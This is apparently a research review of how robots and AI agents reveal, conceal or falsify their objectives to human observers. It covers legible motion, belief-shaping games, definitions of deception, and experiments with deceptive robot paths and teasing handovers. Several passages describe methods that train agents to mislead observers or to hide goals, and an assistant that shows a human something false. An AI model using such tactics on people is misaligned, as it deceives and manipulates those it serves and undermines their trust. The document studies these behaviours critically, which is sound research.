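The software first solves the game in which everyone knows θ, for every possible value of θ. These solutions predict how an uncertain agent will act, because it always behaves as if its current estimate were correct and everyone knew it. They also predict how it will learn, because it compares the informed agent's action with the one it expected. The uncertain agent is thus a trusting observer, and the informed agent can include the uncertain agent's estimates in its planning, just as the plate-carrying robot did with the human's belief. To make this practical for continuous motion, Li and colleagues repeatedly approximate the game by one with linear dynamics and quadratic costs,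 which computers can solve quickly.

In the simplest case, θ is a single number, and the informed agent's ordinary action changes by k for each unit of θ. The uncertain agent then updates its estimate as follows:

new estimate = old estimate + αk × (observed action − expected action)

Here α is the size of the learning step. If the informed agent simply acts as it would if everyone knew θ, the difference between the two actions is k × (θ − old estimate), so

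new error = (1 − αk²) × old error

The error shrinks exponentially as long as 1 − αk² stays between −1 and 1 and at least some fixed distance from both. If αk² is 0.2, for example, each step removes a fifth of the remaining error, and 11% of the original error is left after ten steps.

When θ is a list of numbers, a matrix K replaces k. Li and colleagues prove that the estimates can converge exponentially if KᵀK is positive definite and the largest singular value of I − αKᵀK is below 1 at every step. The first condition means that every change in θ must alter the informed agent's action. If part of θ doesn't affect the agent's actions, nobody can learn it by watching, as with the car on the empty highway.

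Ordinary behavior is enough for convergence in their proof, but exaggeration speeds it up because the uncertain agent learns in proportion to how far an action is from the one it expected. If αk² is 0.2, an action that differs from the expected one by five times the usual amount would correct the whole error in one step.

Li and colleagues tried the method on four tasks. In one, two robot arms had to lift a pot by opposite handles. The left arm was aiming for the lower handle, but the right arm initially estimated that it was aiming for the center of the pot. When the left arm put even a small weight on correcting this estimate, the right arm learned faster than when the left arm ignored its learning. With a larger weight, the left arm exaggerated its movement and the right arm headed straight for the other handle. In another task, a pilot changed the landing site of a simulated lunar lander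 partway through. The autopilot's estimate quickly changed to match, although the researchers had computed the pilot's strategy assuming the site would stay the same.

In all four tasks, the uncertain agent was a machine that learned by the rule the informed agent expected. In three of them, the informed agent represented a human. The results show that the planning works when the informed agent's model of the uncertain agent is right, but the tasks didn't test whether people would learn from a robot in the same way.

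### When correcting a belief isn't worth it

When ρ₂ is zero, a false estimate matters to the informed agent only if it leads the other agent to do something that makes the task harder. Correcting the estimate usually requires departing from the most efficient action, so the informed agent will correct it only if the improvement in the other agent's behavior outweighs the extra effort.

Li and colleagues show this with a human and a robot turning a table to an angle that only the human knows. The table starts at 0.6 radians (about 35°), and the robot initially estimates that the human wants 0.1. When the human wants 1.1, guiding the robot toward the right estimate is worth the effort. When the human wants 0.3, the table is already close, so the human concentrates on turning it instead. The robot's estimate then improves more slowly than if the human had ignored its learning, but the table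 reaches the right angle sooner and the human's cost function has a lower value. The direction of the robot's error may also help, since a robot aiming for 0.1 would at first turn the table the same way as one aiming for 0.3.

Li and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the informed agent can do better than it would if everyone knew θ. They present this as a benefit of demonstrating intent strategically, but in their proof the uncertain agents' estimates start out correct. The informed agent's equilibrium strategy is already its best response to agents who know θ, so it can gain only by making those estimates wrong. The plate-carrying robot gains the same way when it brings one plate instead of two. The informed agent has a reason to correct the other agents' beliefs as an end in itself only when ρ₂ is positive.

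### Sharing and hiding with the same method

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, control this choice with the sign of a single number. Their agent, Alice, knows which of several goals is worth a reward, and she learns to maximize

expected reward + w × I(action; goal | state)

The second term is the mutual information between her action and her goal, averaged over the situations she encounters. It measures how much an observer who knows her strategy could learn about the goal from her next move. With two equally likely goals, each move carries one bit of information if she always goes left for one and right for the other, and none if she goes up for both. A positive w (β in the original notation) rewards her for revealing the goal, and a negative w rewards her for hiding it.

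The first test used a five-by-five grid with possible goals in the two top corners. With a positive w, Alice moved sideways toward her goal immediately. With a negative w, she went up as far as she could before turning. This kept the observer uncertain about her goal without lengthening her path. The researchers then trained a second agent, Bob, who had to infer the goal by watching her. Bob took about 30% longer to reach it when Alice hid her goal than when she shared it.

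In the second test, Alice had to take a longer route to hide which door was correct. She could pick up a key that opened only that door, or go farther for a master key that opened both. With a positive w or none, she took the shorter route, and Bob, who started closer to the doors, beat or tied with her almost every time. With a negative w, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs. Bob then beat or tied with her much less than half the time.

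Alice didn't need a model of Bob, which is useful when training with a real partner would be dangerous or expensive. But mutual information is only an upper limit on what an observer can learn. Someone with limited time or attention may miss a signal that a perfect observer would notice.

Jiang, Croft and Burke (2024), in *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction*, rewarded a robot for letting the other party's past actions affect its own, expecting that a responsive robot would be easier to interpret. When people met a physical robot in a corridor, the added responsiveness improved their performance if they were collaborating with it but reduced it if they were competing. In a virtual version, it had helped people in both cases.

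A robot may also need to reveal its objective to one observer while hiding it from another. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) describes a planner that makes a path clear to a friendly observer and ambiguous or misleading to an unfriendly one, depending on which parts of the path each can see.

In all these methods, the designer decides whether the agent should inform or conceal. In *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026), the task reward determines this instead. The agent predicts how each observer will update its beliefs over the next few moves, and a neural network learns how much reward tends to follow from each combination of beliefs. The agent then adjusts its strategy to produce the beliefs that lead to more reward, whether or not they are true.

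The researchers tested this in games with hidden roles. In Avalon, two spies try to sabotage a team of three without revealing who they are. The agent won 34% of games with standard reinforcement learning and 24% with an earlier method that always rewards deception. With the new method, it won 42% when it looked three moves ahead and treated all observers as having its own view of the game. It won 56% when it looked one move ahead and estimated each observer's view separately. In a game with more complicated visual scenes, the agent seemed to do best looking three moves ahead (21% of games won) and did worse looking five ahead (7%), though results varied widely between runs. All the players were programs that had trained together, so it isn't clear how the strategies would work against people.

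### Showing a person what the robot has understood

People with motor impairments can use a joystick to control a robot arm that guesses which object they are reaching for and helps them reach it. The person knows the goal but can't see the robot's guess. If two objects lie in nearly the same direction, an efficient movement doesn't show which one the robot has guessed, so the person has to keep steering in case it is wrong.

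Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, make the arm's movements reveal its guess. At each moment, the software scores possible movements by

log P(movement | guessed goal) − log P(movement | most similar alternative)

where each probability is how likely a person pursuing that goal would be to make the movement. It then balances this score against progress toward the guessed goal. Because it evaluates one movement at a time, it can respond immediately to the joystick. The robot also takes more control as it becomes more confident and gets closer to the object, and finishes the task alone if the person lets go.

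In a simulation with 20 people and two adjacent targets, the researchers paused each trial halfway and asked which target the robot had inferred. People answered correctly 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, barely better than chance. Accuracy rose to 96% with a moderate weight on legibility and 99% with a high one. The high weight didn't improve people's ratings of the collaboration further than the moderate one had, and some people found the robot too assertive.

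Another 15 people used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. Legible assistance reduced the effort they put into steering by 27% and raised their average rating of how intuitive the robot was from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10. With it, each reach took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9.

This evidence is much stronger than the small effect in the original videos, perhaps because the targets were so close together that ordinary movements revealed almost nothing. But the study didn't test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. Legible movement should make the mistake easier to notice, but a confident robot also takes more control, which may make the mistake harder for the person to correct.

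### What clarity costs

The lost time is easy to measure, but whether it is worthwhile depends on the task. An extra second per reach may be worth it for someone who finds steering tiring. On a production line where a robot makes thousands of reaches a day and the workers already know where each part goes, the same delay would have no benefit.

A wrong model of the observer is harder to detect. Suppose an informed agent in Li and colleagues' game exaggerates fivefold because it expects the other agent to correct 20% of the error in its estimate of θ at each ordinary step. If the other agent actually corrects 40%, its estimate overshoots θ and ends up equally far away on the other side. If it corrects only 10%, half the error remains. Li and colleagues assume the informed agent knows both the learning rule and the initial estimates. They suggest that frequent replanning could reduce the harm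 from a mismatch, and that future versions might infer both during the task.

Sane and colleagues prove that when a robot plans several moves ahead, the error in its prediction of an observer's belief can grow in proportion to the number of moves. With two possible roles and an error of up to 0.05 in the log-likelihoods at each move, the prediction could be off by up to 5 percentage points after one move and 25 after five. Looking further ahead lets the robot plan more elaborate signals, but it can predict less accurately how observers will interpret them.

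For physical motion, the main difficulty is finding out what each person considers efficient. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that a robot could learn this from people's own demonstrations, or that people could become familiar with how the robot moves. In their early results, familiarization helped people predict fairly natural motion but had severe limitations, especially when the robot moved less naturally.

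## Deception about a robot's objective: definitions and experiments

A robot that brings one plate when it could easily bring two gives a trusting human a false belief about its objective without stating anything false, and it gains from that belief. Many people would call this deception. Researchers define the word in different ways, however, and their definitions no longer agree when the human is strategic or the robot reveals nothing at all.

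### Four definitions

The simplest definition of deceiving someone is causing them to believe something false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* takes this definition from the dictionary and explains why it may be too broad. Under this definition, a white object deceives people when it looks red in a certain light, and Steffi deceives Paul if she mentions a talk about the philosopher David Lewis and Paul assumes she means C. S. Lewis.

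In *Acting Deceptively*, Wagner and Arkin adopt a second definition, from Bond and Robinson, that adds a benefit: deception is a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. This covers a grasshopper whose coloring makes predators see rock and moss, even though the grasshopper doesn't intend to fool them. Wagner and Arkin's own example is a military robot that hides from enemy soldiers in one of three corridors and leaves tracks leading to another. The soldiers know what they want, but the tracks mislead them about which corridor is worth searching.

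In *A Theory of Deception* (2010), the economists Ettinger and Jehiel focus on the observer's reasoning. They define deception as choosing actions that lead someone to a mistaken inference, in order to take advantage of the mistake. The people in their model know how others behave on average but not in each situation, and they adopt the simplest theory that fits what they know. Ettinger and Jehiel compare this to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain behavior by someone's character and overlook the circumstances. The trusting human similarly attributes the single plate to the robot's objective and overlooks what the robot stands to gain from the impression it makes.

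Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, compares the belief that an action produced with the beliefs that other available actions would have produced. An action is deceptive if, for some other action,

belief after this action = p × (belief after the other action) + (1 − p) × (a belief that rules out the truth)

where p is less than 1 and the other action would have left the truth some probability. In other words, the action dilutes a more accurate belief with false possibilities. Sobel treats harm as a separate question, so an action can deceive people and still help them.

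### The definitions applied to three cases

Suppose the robot's θ is 0.2 and the human starts with the uniform prior from 0 to 1.5. After seeing one plate, the trusting human is certain that θ is between 1/3 and 1. All four definitions count this as deception, because the belief is false, the robot gains from it, the human reached it by a faulty inference, and two plates would have produced a more accurate belief.

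The strategic human correctly concludes that θ is between 1/7 and 1, although the average estimate of 4/7 is much too high for this robot. Ettinger and Jehiel's definition doesn't apply because the human's inference contains no mistake. Bond and Robinson's probably doesn't either, because what the single plate communicates to this human is true. Whether the dictionary definition applies depends on what counts as belief. The human gives a 78% chance that θ is above 1/3, which is false, and it isn't clear whether being 78% sure of something amounts to believing it.

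Less obviously, bringing one plate isn't deceptive under Sobel's definition, because it is the only action after which the strategic human still assigns the true value of θ any probability. If the robot had brought two plates, the human would have wrongly concluded that θ was below 1/7, knowing that a robot with a higher θ would bring fewer. If it had brought none, the human would have wrongly concluded that θ was above 1.

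A robot can still deceive a strategic observer in Sobel's sense. In Peng and colleagues' model of an intersection, some self-driving cars that intend to stop nudge forward. The nudge is deceptive because staying still would have revealed their intention. This is true even if the other driver knows exactly how often such cars nudge forward and reasons correctly about it.

Now suppose that every robot brings one plate, whatever its θ. A human who knows this learns nothing and keeps an average estimate of 0.75. This is even further from 0.2 than the strategic human's estimate, but the robot didn't cause the error. Under Sobel's definition, whether the robot's action was deceptive depends on how the human would have reacted to two plates. If the human would have ignored them too, no action could have been deceptive. If the human would have taken them as a sign that θ was below 1/3, bringing one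 plate was deceptive.

| Definition | Trusting human | Strategic human | Robot that reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing a false belief | Yes | Depends on what counts as a belief | No |
| False communication that benefits the communicator | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Exploiting a faulty inference (Ettinger and Jehiel) | Yes | No | No |
| Producing a less accurate belief than another action would have (Sobel) | Yes | No | Only if another action would have been informative |

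Some researchers count concealment as deception. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) divides deception into hiding the truth and showing the false, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can deceive by staying silent. The choice of definition affects what a rule against deception would require. A rule against exploiting faulty inferences would permit a robot to always conceal its objective, while a rule based on Sobel's definition could require the robot to act informatively even when that made its task harder.

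### Whether a robot has to intend it

Philosophers disagree about whether someone can deceive by accident. Many think not, and use "mislead" for accidental cases. On the traditional definition, deceiving means intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. This definition is hard to apply to robots like the plate-carrying one, which misleads people without being programmed to.

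*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) defines intention and belief in terms of behavior. An agent S deceives an agent T about a claim if S intentionally causes T's decision, T falsely believes the claim, and S doesn't believe it. The definition doesn't require S to have conscious thoughts.

In the plates example, a simple behavioral test for deception is whether the robot would still bring only one plate if that didn't affect what the human did next. If the human were going to wait regardless, the robot would do better to carry two plates each time, so it brings only one because of how the human will react. A robot that accidentally drops its second plate may leave the human with the same false belief, but it would have dropped the plate whatever the human was going to do.

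This suggests a working definition, that a robot deceives when it acts to cause a false belief because that belief serves its ends. The word "because" excludes the dropped plate without requiring the robot to have a mind. The definition leaves open who is responsible, since the engineers may have written the misleading behavior themselves or written a reward function that unexpectedly produced it.

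### Honest until it matters

Deception that exploits faulty inferences works only if people make those inferences predictably. Crawford (2019) points out in *Deceived while Rational?* that standard game theory has trouble explaining why they would. When a sender and a receiver have opposing interests and the sender can send any message without penalty, a receiver who understands the sender's incentives should ignore the message. Yet in 1944 the Allies put a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary, and in Crawford's simplified account the Germans overdefended Calais while the Allies landed in Normandy.

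Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, tested their own explanation. In each of 20 rounds, a sender saw whether a hidden number was 0 or 1 and sent a message about it. The receiver made a guess and then found out whether the message had been true. The fifth round counted five times as much as the others. One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. The others were people who earned more the further the receiver's guess was from the truth. They had to lie in about half the rounds but could choose which ones, and the receivers knew the overall rate of lying.

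About 27% of the human senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth. This works against a receiver who assumes that human senders are as likely to lie as to tell the truth in each round. After four true messages, that receiver's odds that the sender is the computer rise from 1:4 to 16:4, a probability of 80%, so the receiver expects only a 10% chance of a lie in the fifth round. In fact, the humans who used this strategy made up about 22% of all senders, slightly more than the computers, which made up 20%.

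Receivers trusted these senders too much, and the senders who used the tactic earned more than those who didn't. Telling receivers that human senders wanted them to guess wrong made little difference the first two times they played. Ettinger and Jehiel could explain most of the results by assuming that three quarters of participants reasoned in this coarse way, but they couldn't explain why only 5% of senders used the tactic when the game ended right after the important round.

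People in this experiment knew that some senders lied. A person who has never considered that a robot might act to influence what they believe could be easier to mislead, although a robot's actions, unlike these messages, usually take time or energy.

### Pulling a table the wrong way

Losey and Sadigh simulated a human and a robot pushing a table along a line toward a goal. Each tried to minimize

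squared error at the end + θ × squared effort

with a separate θ for each of them. The error included any remaining distance and speed. The robot's θ averaged 5 and the human's averaged 1, so effort was more costly for the robot. But the human started out believing that the robot's θ was only about 0.1 and expected it to push hard.

The conservative and optimistic robots always pushed the table toward the goal, but the robot that planned for a trusting human began by pulling it away. At each step, the simulated human compared the robot's action with the one they expected and adjusted their estimate of θ to reduce the difference. A weak push raised the estimate because it suggested that the robot's objective penalized effort. A pull was even further from the expected push, so it raised the estimate more, and the human took over.

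This robot used more effort in total than the other two, but its overall cost was lower because the table ended up closest to the goal. The human's cost also fell, probably because the human had been relying on a partner for whom pushing was about five times as costly.

Losey and Sadigh say that the robot misled the human into thinking it had no interest in the goal. However, the human's first estimate of θ was about fifty times too low, so raising it was initially a correction. Raising it would produce a false belief only if the estimate went well past 5. The definition in *ℵ-IPOMDP* requires the deceiver to gain from a false belief and the victim to act against their own interest. It excludes this case because the human did better than with a robot that never tried to influence them.

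The tactic can backfire if the human doesn't learn from it. When Losey and Sadigh simulated people who never changed their estimate, or who expected the robot to repeat its last action, pulling could leave the robot worse off than the conservative or optimistic strategy, because it had moved the table the wrong way without any benefit. Robots that assumed a faster learner pulled less and so lost less, which is why Losey and Sadigh recommend starting from that assumption when the robot's model of the person is uncertain.

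### The pendulum study

To test the idea on real people, Losey and Sadigh asked 10 volunteers to balance a simulated pendulum on a cart by pressing keys. A virtual robot also pushed the cart. In five trials it helped throughout, and in another five it began by unbalancing the pendulum so that the person would take over.

When the robot unbalanced the pendulum, people spent more time controlling the cart (p < 0.001), but the pendulum stayed upright for less time (p < 0.05). Average agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright fell from 5.60 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. People's ratings of how well they understood the robot's objective did not fall significantly (5.45 to 5.05). Losey and Sadigh conclude that the robot misled them.

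That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The researchers gave the robot an extra reward for getting the person involved, so participants who said that its goal was different from theirs were partly right. Unbalancing the pendulum also makes the task harder, and people might have pressed more keys because the pendulum was falling, whatever they thought the robot's goal was.

The researchers wrote a simple rule for the robot's behavior by hand. They based it loosely on the trusting model but didn't calculate it from the model, so the study didn't test whether the planning method would produce useful behavior with real people. With only 10 participants, the study could also easily have missed a real drop in how well people felt they understood the robot.

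### Motion toward the wrong goal

*Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015), which expands on a 2014 conference paper, gives stronger evidence that a robot can cause a false belief. It defines deceptive motion as motion that tricks an observer into thinking that the robot isn't heading for its actual goal.

They first asked six people and a professional animator to draw deceptive paths for a dot with two possible goals. About two thirds of the non-animators' paths exaggerated movement toward the wrong goal before turning to the right one. Others switched back and forth, or stayed between the goals for as long as possible.

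The researchers then generated such paths with the formula for legible motion, which predicts how likely an observer is to infer each goal from the path so far. They changed what the software optimized:

- An exaggerated path maximizes the probability of a decoy goal, averaged over the motion.
- A switching path makes the decoy and the actual goal look more likely in turn.
- An ambiguous path minimizes the difference between the probabilities of the two goals.

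For example, if there are two cups on a table, a deceptive robot hand could curve to the right, as it would in a legible reach for the right-hand cup, and then take the left-hand one.

In tests with 313 people online, exaggerated paths fooled observers most often, followed by ambiguous and then switching ones. Many people who saw the ambiguous path were unsure where the dot was going, but a surprising number were confident that it was "clearly" heading for one of the goals, when it was moving straight between them. So people can form false beliefs about a robot's goal even when its movement reveals nothing about it.

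The smoothness of the generated path was a weakness. In a separate test, 65% of people identified the actual goal near the end, once the dot had started to turn. A path drawn by an ordinary participant, which hovered around the decoy first, kept people guessing wrong for longer. The method also worked for a robot arm reaching for one of two bottles, in a test with 120 people. The deception works because people assume that robots move efficiently. Those it fooled often reasoned that the arm's first movement would have been inefficient if it were reaching for the other bottle.

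Exaggerating a path toward the wrong goal works less well when a robot does it repeatedly. Dragan and colleagues showed 51 people six situations in a row, stopping each one halfway to ask for a prediction and then revealing the outcome. The exaggerated path fooled everyone in the first situation, while the ambiguous path fooled about 40%. By the sixth, the exaggerated path had lost much of its effect. If a robot with two possible goals always moves as if heading for the wrong one, people can predict the other.

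A mixed strategy did best overall. The robot deceived people the first time, then chose at random between movements that suggested the wrong goal and movements that suggested the right one. Its movements were then useless as evidence of its goal, but over six situations people tended to keep believing them, apparently because they were sometimes accurate.

### Trust, and tricks that look like accidents

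To find out how people feel about such a robot, Dragan and colleagues had 12 people play a game against a robot arm, guessing which bottle it would take and trying to grab that bottle first. The arm moved directly to its target in two practice rounds and deceptively in the third. Afterwards, people rated the robot as a better opponent but less trustworthy. They also found it more engaging, though this increase was no longer significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. One participant's trust didn't fall, because the robot had broken no rules. Others agreed that it had played fairly but said they trusted it less now that they knew it could trick them.

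Seven of the 12 thought the robot had deceived them intentionally. Of the other five, two thought a programmer had created the movement by hand, and three thought the arm had to move that way, one of whom said it "had to stretch its arm out". People who think the arm had to move that way have no reason to expect another trick. Trust appeared to fall less among those who saw the trick as unintentional, but the groups are far too small to be sure.

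People may also enjoy a trick while trusting the robot less. In *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025) built a robot arm that imitates vendors who offer customers an ice cream cone and repeatedly pull it away. The robot held a fake cone on a 55 cm rod and dodged people's hands with five tricks before offering the cone again. Each participant experienced both this handover and an ordinary one, in random order. The researchers recruited 91 people without mentioning deception and analyzed data from 90.

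People found the teasing handover more enjoyable, engaging and challenging. They also thought the robot was slightly more competent, but rated it as less reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent, and felt less safe. The effects on pleasure, reliability and perceived safety were large. Neither doubling nor halving the length of the teasing significantly changed the ratings. People who failed to get the cone felt no less safe than those who succeeded, so the drop in perceived safety seems to have come from the robot's behavior rather than frustration at the outcome.

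It is less clear how much of this was due to deception, because the teasing handover was also longer and livelier than the ordinary one, and the study did not compare it with an equally lively show without dodging. The false beliefs were also brief. Most people probably understood what the robot was doing after it had pulled the cone away once or twice, and their lower ratings of its reliability were then accurate. Kim and colleagues recommend such tricks for entertainment, hospitality or retail, but expect the loss of trust to be unacceptable in healthcare, transport or industrial work.

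### Deceiving patients for their own good

Healthcare is also where the case for benign deception is strongest. A robot that helps a patient exercise a weak arm can do too much of the work, leaving the patient less practice. Losey and Sadigh suggest that the robot could use the patient's trust to avoid this. If it seemed reluctant to help, the patient might do more.

The available evidence concerns false feedback about patients' own performance, not about the robot's objective. In Brewer, Klatzky and Matsuoka (2004), *Effects of Visual Feedback Distortion for the Elderly and the Motor-Impaired*, a distorted display led elderly participants to produce 72.5% more force, and one person with a motor impairment to produce 97.7% more. In the method described in the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *feedback distortion for rehabilitation*, the display changes gradually, so that a patient has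 to perform better to get the same result on the screen. One patient with a brain injury did not notice a distortion that eventually reached 92%, and gained strength and range of motion.

When judging their effort, people seem to rely on the screen more than on their own muscles. *Perceptual Limits for a Robotic Rehabilitation Environment Using Visual Feedback Distortion* (Brewer, Fagan and colleagues, 2005) found that the displayed force accounted for 99% of the variation in one measure of perceived effort, even when the display was wrong. *Visual Feedback Manipulation for Hand Rehabilitation in a Robotic Environment* (Brewer, 2006) then tested the method on three patients with long-term effects of a stroke or brain injury. All three exceeded the performance predicted by their initial assessments and had better use of their hands or arms afterwards. With three patients, it's impossible to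 tell how much of the improvement came from the deception and how much from practice.

Someone who judges actions by their results can easily defend a small deception that restores the use of a hand, because the patient wants to recover and the false belief helps. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies this kind of reasoning to care robots, arguing that a system that pretends to care is deceptive and therefore problematic unless the gain is large enough. It also discusses robots that threaten human dignity or violate Kant's requirement of respect for humanity. Someone who takes that requirement strictly will object to managing patients through false beliefs even when the patients benefit.

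Babel and colleagues don't regard all deception as unethical, but they want stronger forms to have stronger justifications. Their framework is about machines that seem more human than they are. It allows an exercise coach to imply that it has intentions of its own if this helps people live more healthily, and reserves outright claims to have feelings for rare emergencies such as preventing a suicide. They also warn about the consequences when someone recognizes the deception. These could be serious for a patient, who may start to doubt a robot's safety warnings after discovering that it has been feigning reluctance.

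Someone also has to decide what counts as a benefit. In the table simulation, the researchers wrote the human's cost function, so they could calculate that the human was better off. In the pendulum study, the researchers decided that more involvement was good and rewarded the robot for it, although participants did less well at their task of keeping the pendulum upright. A therapist who knows a patient's goals has a better basis for deciding than the designer of a general-purpose robot, but may still confuse what the patient should want with what the patient does want.

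A robot might get the same results honestly, by telling the patient that it will help less today because practice matters more than finishing quickly. The pendulum study had no condition in which the robot openly asked people to take over, so it can't show that unbalancing the pendulum worked better than asking would have. If false feedback proved much more effective than an open challenge, patients could agree beforehand to a course of therapy in which the display will sometimes be wrong, without knowing when. Their agreement would answer much of the objection about respect, but it might weaken the effect, since patients who expect distortion may pay more attention to what they feel in their muscles.

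## Concealment when human and robot share one reward

The plate-carrying robot gains from the human's false belief because it prefers the human to do the carrying. If both receive exactly the same reward, a belief that leads the human into a worse choice lowers the robot's reward as much as the human's. According to Sagheb and colleagues, such partners have no incentive to mislead each other, but the robot can sometimes do best by acting the same way whatever its abilities, which leaves the human unable to tell what it can do.

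### Why a shared reward should make a robot open

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*. An AI assistant tries to install a program on a remote computer, with a 50% chance of success. A human then decides whether to run an experiment that needs the program. Running it gains 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed, an average of −0.5, so a human who doesn't know the result should do nothing and earn 0. If the assistant turns on a log that shows the result, the human can run the experiment only when it will work, which raises the average to 0.5. An assistant with the same reward as the human should therefore turn on the log, even though it may reveal the assistant's failure.

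Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, make the general argument by contrast with reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a system to give answers that people rate highly. Such a system can gain by fooling its raters, but a system that shares the human's actual reward gains nothing by making its results look better than they are. In their games the human knows the reward and the assistant has to learn it, but the argument doesn't depend on which of them knows the reward.

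Game theorists have found some support for it. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who knows something and a receiver who acts on the sender's signal. Under certain assumptions, the signals are more informative when their preferences are more similar. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, describe a class of games in which extra information benefits every player. Emmons and colleagues note that this class includes games with identical payoffs.

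A shared reward doesn't guarantee openness. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, points out that when messages are free and don't affect payoffs, there is always an equilibrium in which they carry no information. If the receiver ignores every message, the sender loses nothing by sending meaningless ones, and if the messages are meaningless, the receiver is right to ignore them. With identical payoffs, both players would do at least as well in an equilibrium where the messages mean something, but they might not reach it.

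The argument also assumes that conveying the information takes no extra time or effort, that there is time to use it, and that the human learns from it correctly. The first assumption often fails when robots communicate by moving. In *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (2025), people and a robot carried an object past an obstacle together. Teams took longer with a robot that communicated through its motion than with one of the two comparison robots, because they followed wider paths.

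### When people do better with less information

Emmons and colleagues looked for cases where an assistant with the human's own reward would restrict what the human sees. In one, the human wants to install a program and sees a list of the available versions. The assistant knows which versions will work on this computer, but can only remove versions from the list. Its best policy is to remove the ones that won't work. Each removal by itself leaves the human with less information, but a human who knows the policy can infer that every version still listed will work.

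A similar result holds in general. There is always a best pair of policies for the human and the assistant in which the assistant's policy, taken as a whole, doesn't withhold anything it could have revealed without affecting the task. The proof relies on the human being able to ignore information that isn't useful.

People who make mistakes may not manage that. Suppose a command has two settings, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. A human who reads a long manual learns which setting is better and by how much. One who reads a short summary learns only which is better, so they value that setting at its average, 4. The human chooses by the softmax with β = 1. With the summary, they pick the better setting 98% of the time and earn 3.93 on average. With the manual, they almost always pick it when the difference is 7 but only 73% of the time when the difference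 is 1, and they earn 3.86 on average.

Emmons and colleagues attribute this to longer documents being easier to misread, but the formula doesn't include length. The manual does worse only because the softmax assumes people make more mistakes when the difference is small, so the example is weak evidence that real people need shorter documents.

An assistant that shares the human's reward may even show them something false. Suppose it needs to learn whether the human prefers computers with powerful graphics chips, but neither of the two available computers has them. If the assistant makes one appear to have such chips, the human's choice reveals the preference, and the assistant can use it in later decisions. A human who believes the display will have a false belief about that computer.

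The assistant wouldn't need this trick if the human could state the preference. Emmons and colleagues have in mind assistants that make so many decisions that asking each time would be a burden. They also point out that communication that is free in theory takes people time and effort in practice, and that people may misunderstand it. They call the assistant's behavior "interference" rather than deception because a human who knew its policy could still assign accurate probabilities, though someone who didn't know the policy might not.

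### A model of capable and confused robots

Sagheb and colleagues return to a robot that communicates only through its actions. In their block tower example, the human doesn't know whether the robot can reach every block (capable) or only the nearer ones (confused). The value of a situation depends on the physical state s and on the human's belief b:

V(s, b) = r(s) + max Σ b(θ) × V(next s, next b)

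Here r(s) is the reward in state s, θ is the robot's type, and the sum runs over the types. The maximum is over one action for the human, who has to choose without knowing the type, and one action for each type of robot. Because the reward is shared, a single maximization gives everyone's best action, whereas in the plate game each player maximizes a separate reward.

The equation contains no reward for an accurate belief, so a robot gains by informing the human only if the new belief leads to better actions later and those actions add more reward than the team loses by sending the signal.

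Sagheb and colleagues define two kinds of opacity, each for a given starting state and prior:

- The robot is fully opaque if the human always ends with the same belief whichever type the robot is, no matter what the human does.
- The robot is rationally opaque if this is true as long as the human acts optimally.

A robot that never moves is fully opaque, but one that is only rationally opaque might reveal its objective if the human did something unexpected.

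### Five steps to a block

Sagheb and colleagues reduce the problem to movement along a line from 0 to 2 to show that opacity can be optimal. A block at 0 is worth 1 and a block at 2 is worth 2. The team starts at 0.6 and has five steps, and only its final position counts. At each step the human moves 0.2 in either direction or stays still, and the robot's movement is added to the human's. A capable robot moves 0.1 in either direction, but a confused one can only move 0.1 to the left. The human starts with a 20% belief that the robot is capable.

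If everyone knew the robot was capable, the team would move right 0.3 per step and reach the far block just in time. If everyone knew it was confused, the team would go left, because they could get no further right than 1.1. Which way the team should go depends on the robot's type, so it would seem useful for the robot to reveal it.

In the solution Sagheb and colleagues report, however, both types of robot go left at every step whatever the human does, so they are fully opaque. The team takes the near block and earns 1. When the team starts at 1.0, the robot is only rationally opaque. Both types still go left with a human who acts optimally, but if the human moves right at random, the capable robot may turn back toward the far block.

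A human who could interpret the robot's first move correctly would do better. Starting from 0.6, they could move right for one step and watch the robot. A capable robot would also move right, taking the team to 0.9, from which they could still reach the far block. A confused robot would move left, leaving the team at 0.7 with plenty of time to go back. The average reward from this test is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, compared with 1 for going straight to the near block.

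The test fails in the model because the human learns too slowly. Suppose each move to the right raises the human's belief that the robot is capable by 0.1. After one move, the human is only 30% sure. If they went right again with a confused robot, the team would be at 1.0 with three steps left, and could travel only 0.9 back. Continuing is worth at most 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the human turns back for a guaranteed reward of 1. According to the value equation, the test is worthwhile only if each observation changes the belief by more than about 0.35.

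That is a large mistake in learning, because a confused robot can't move right at all, so a single move to the right proves that the robot is capable. Concealment doesn't increase the team's reward here either, since a capable robot could take one step right while the human went left and still reach the near block with time to spare. The example shows that a robot may gain nothing by revealing its type to a slow learner, which is weaker than showing that it gains by hiding it.

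### The false belief that opacity leaves behind

At the end of the example, the human's belief that the robot is capable has fallen from 20% to zero, whether or not the robot is capable. If it is capable, the human is now wrongly certain that it isn't.

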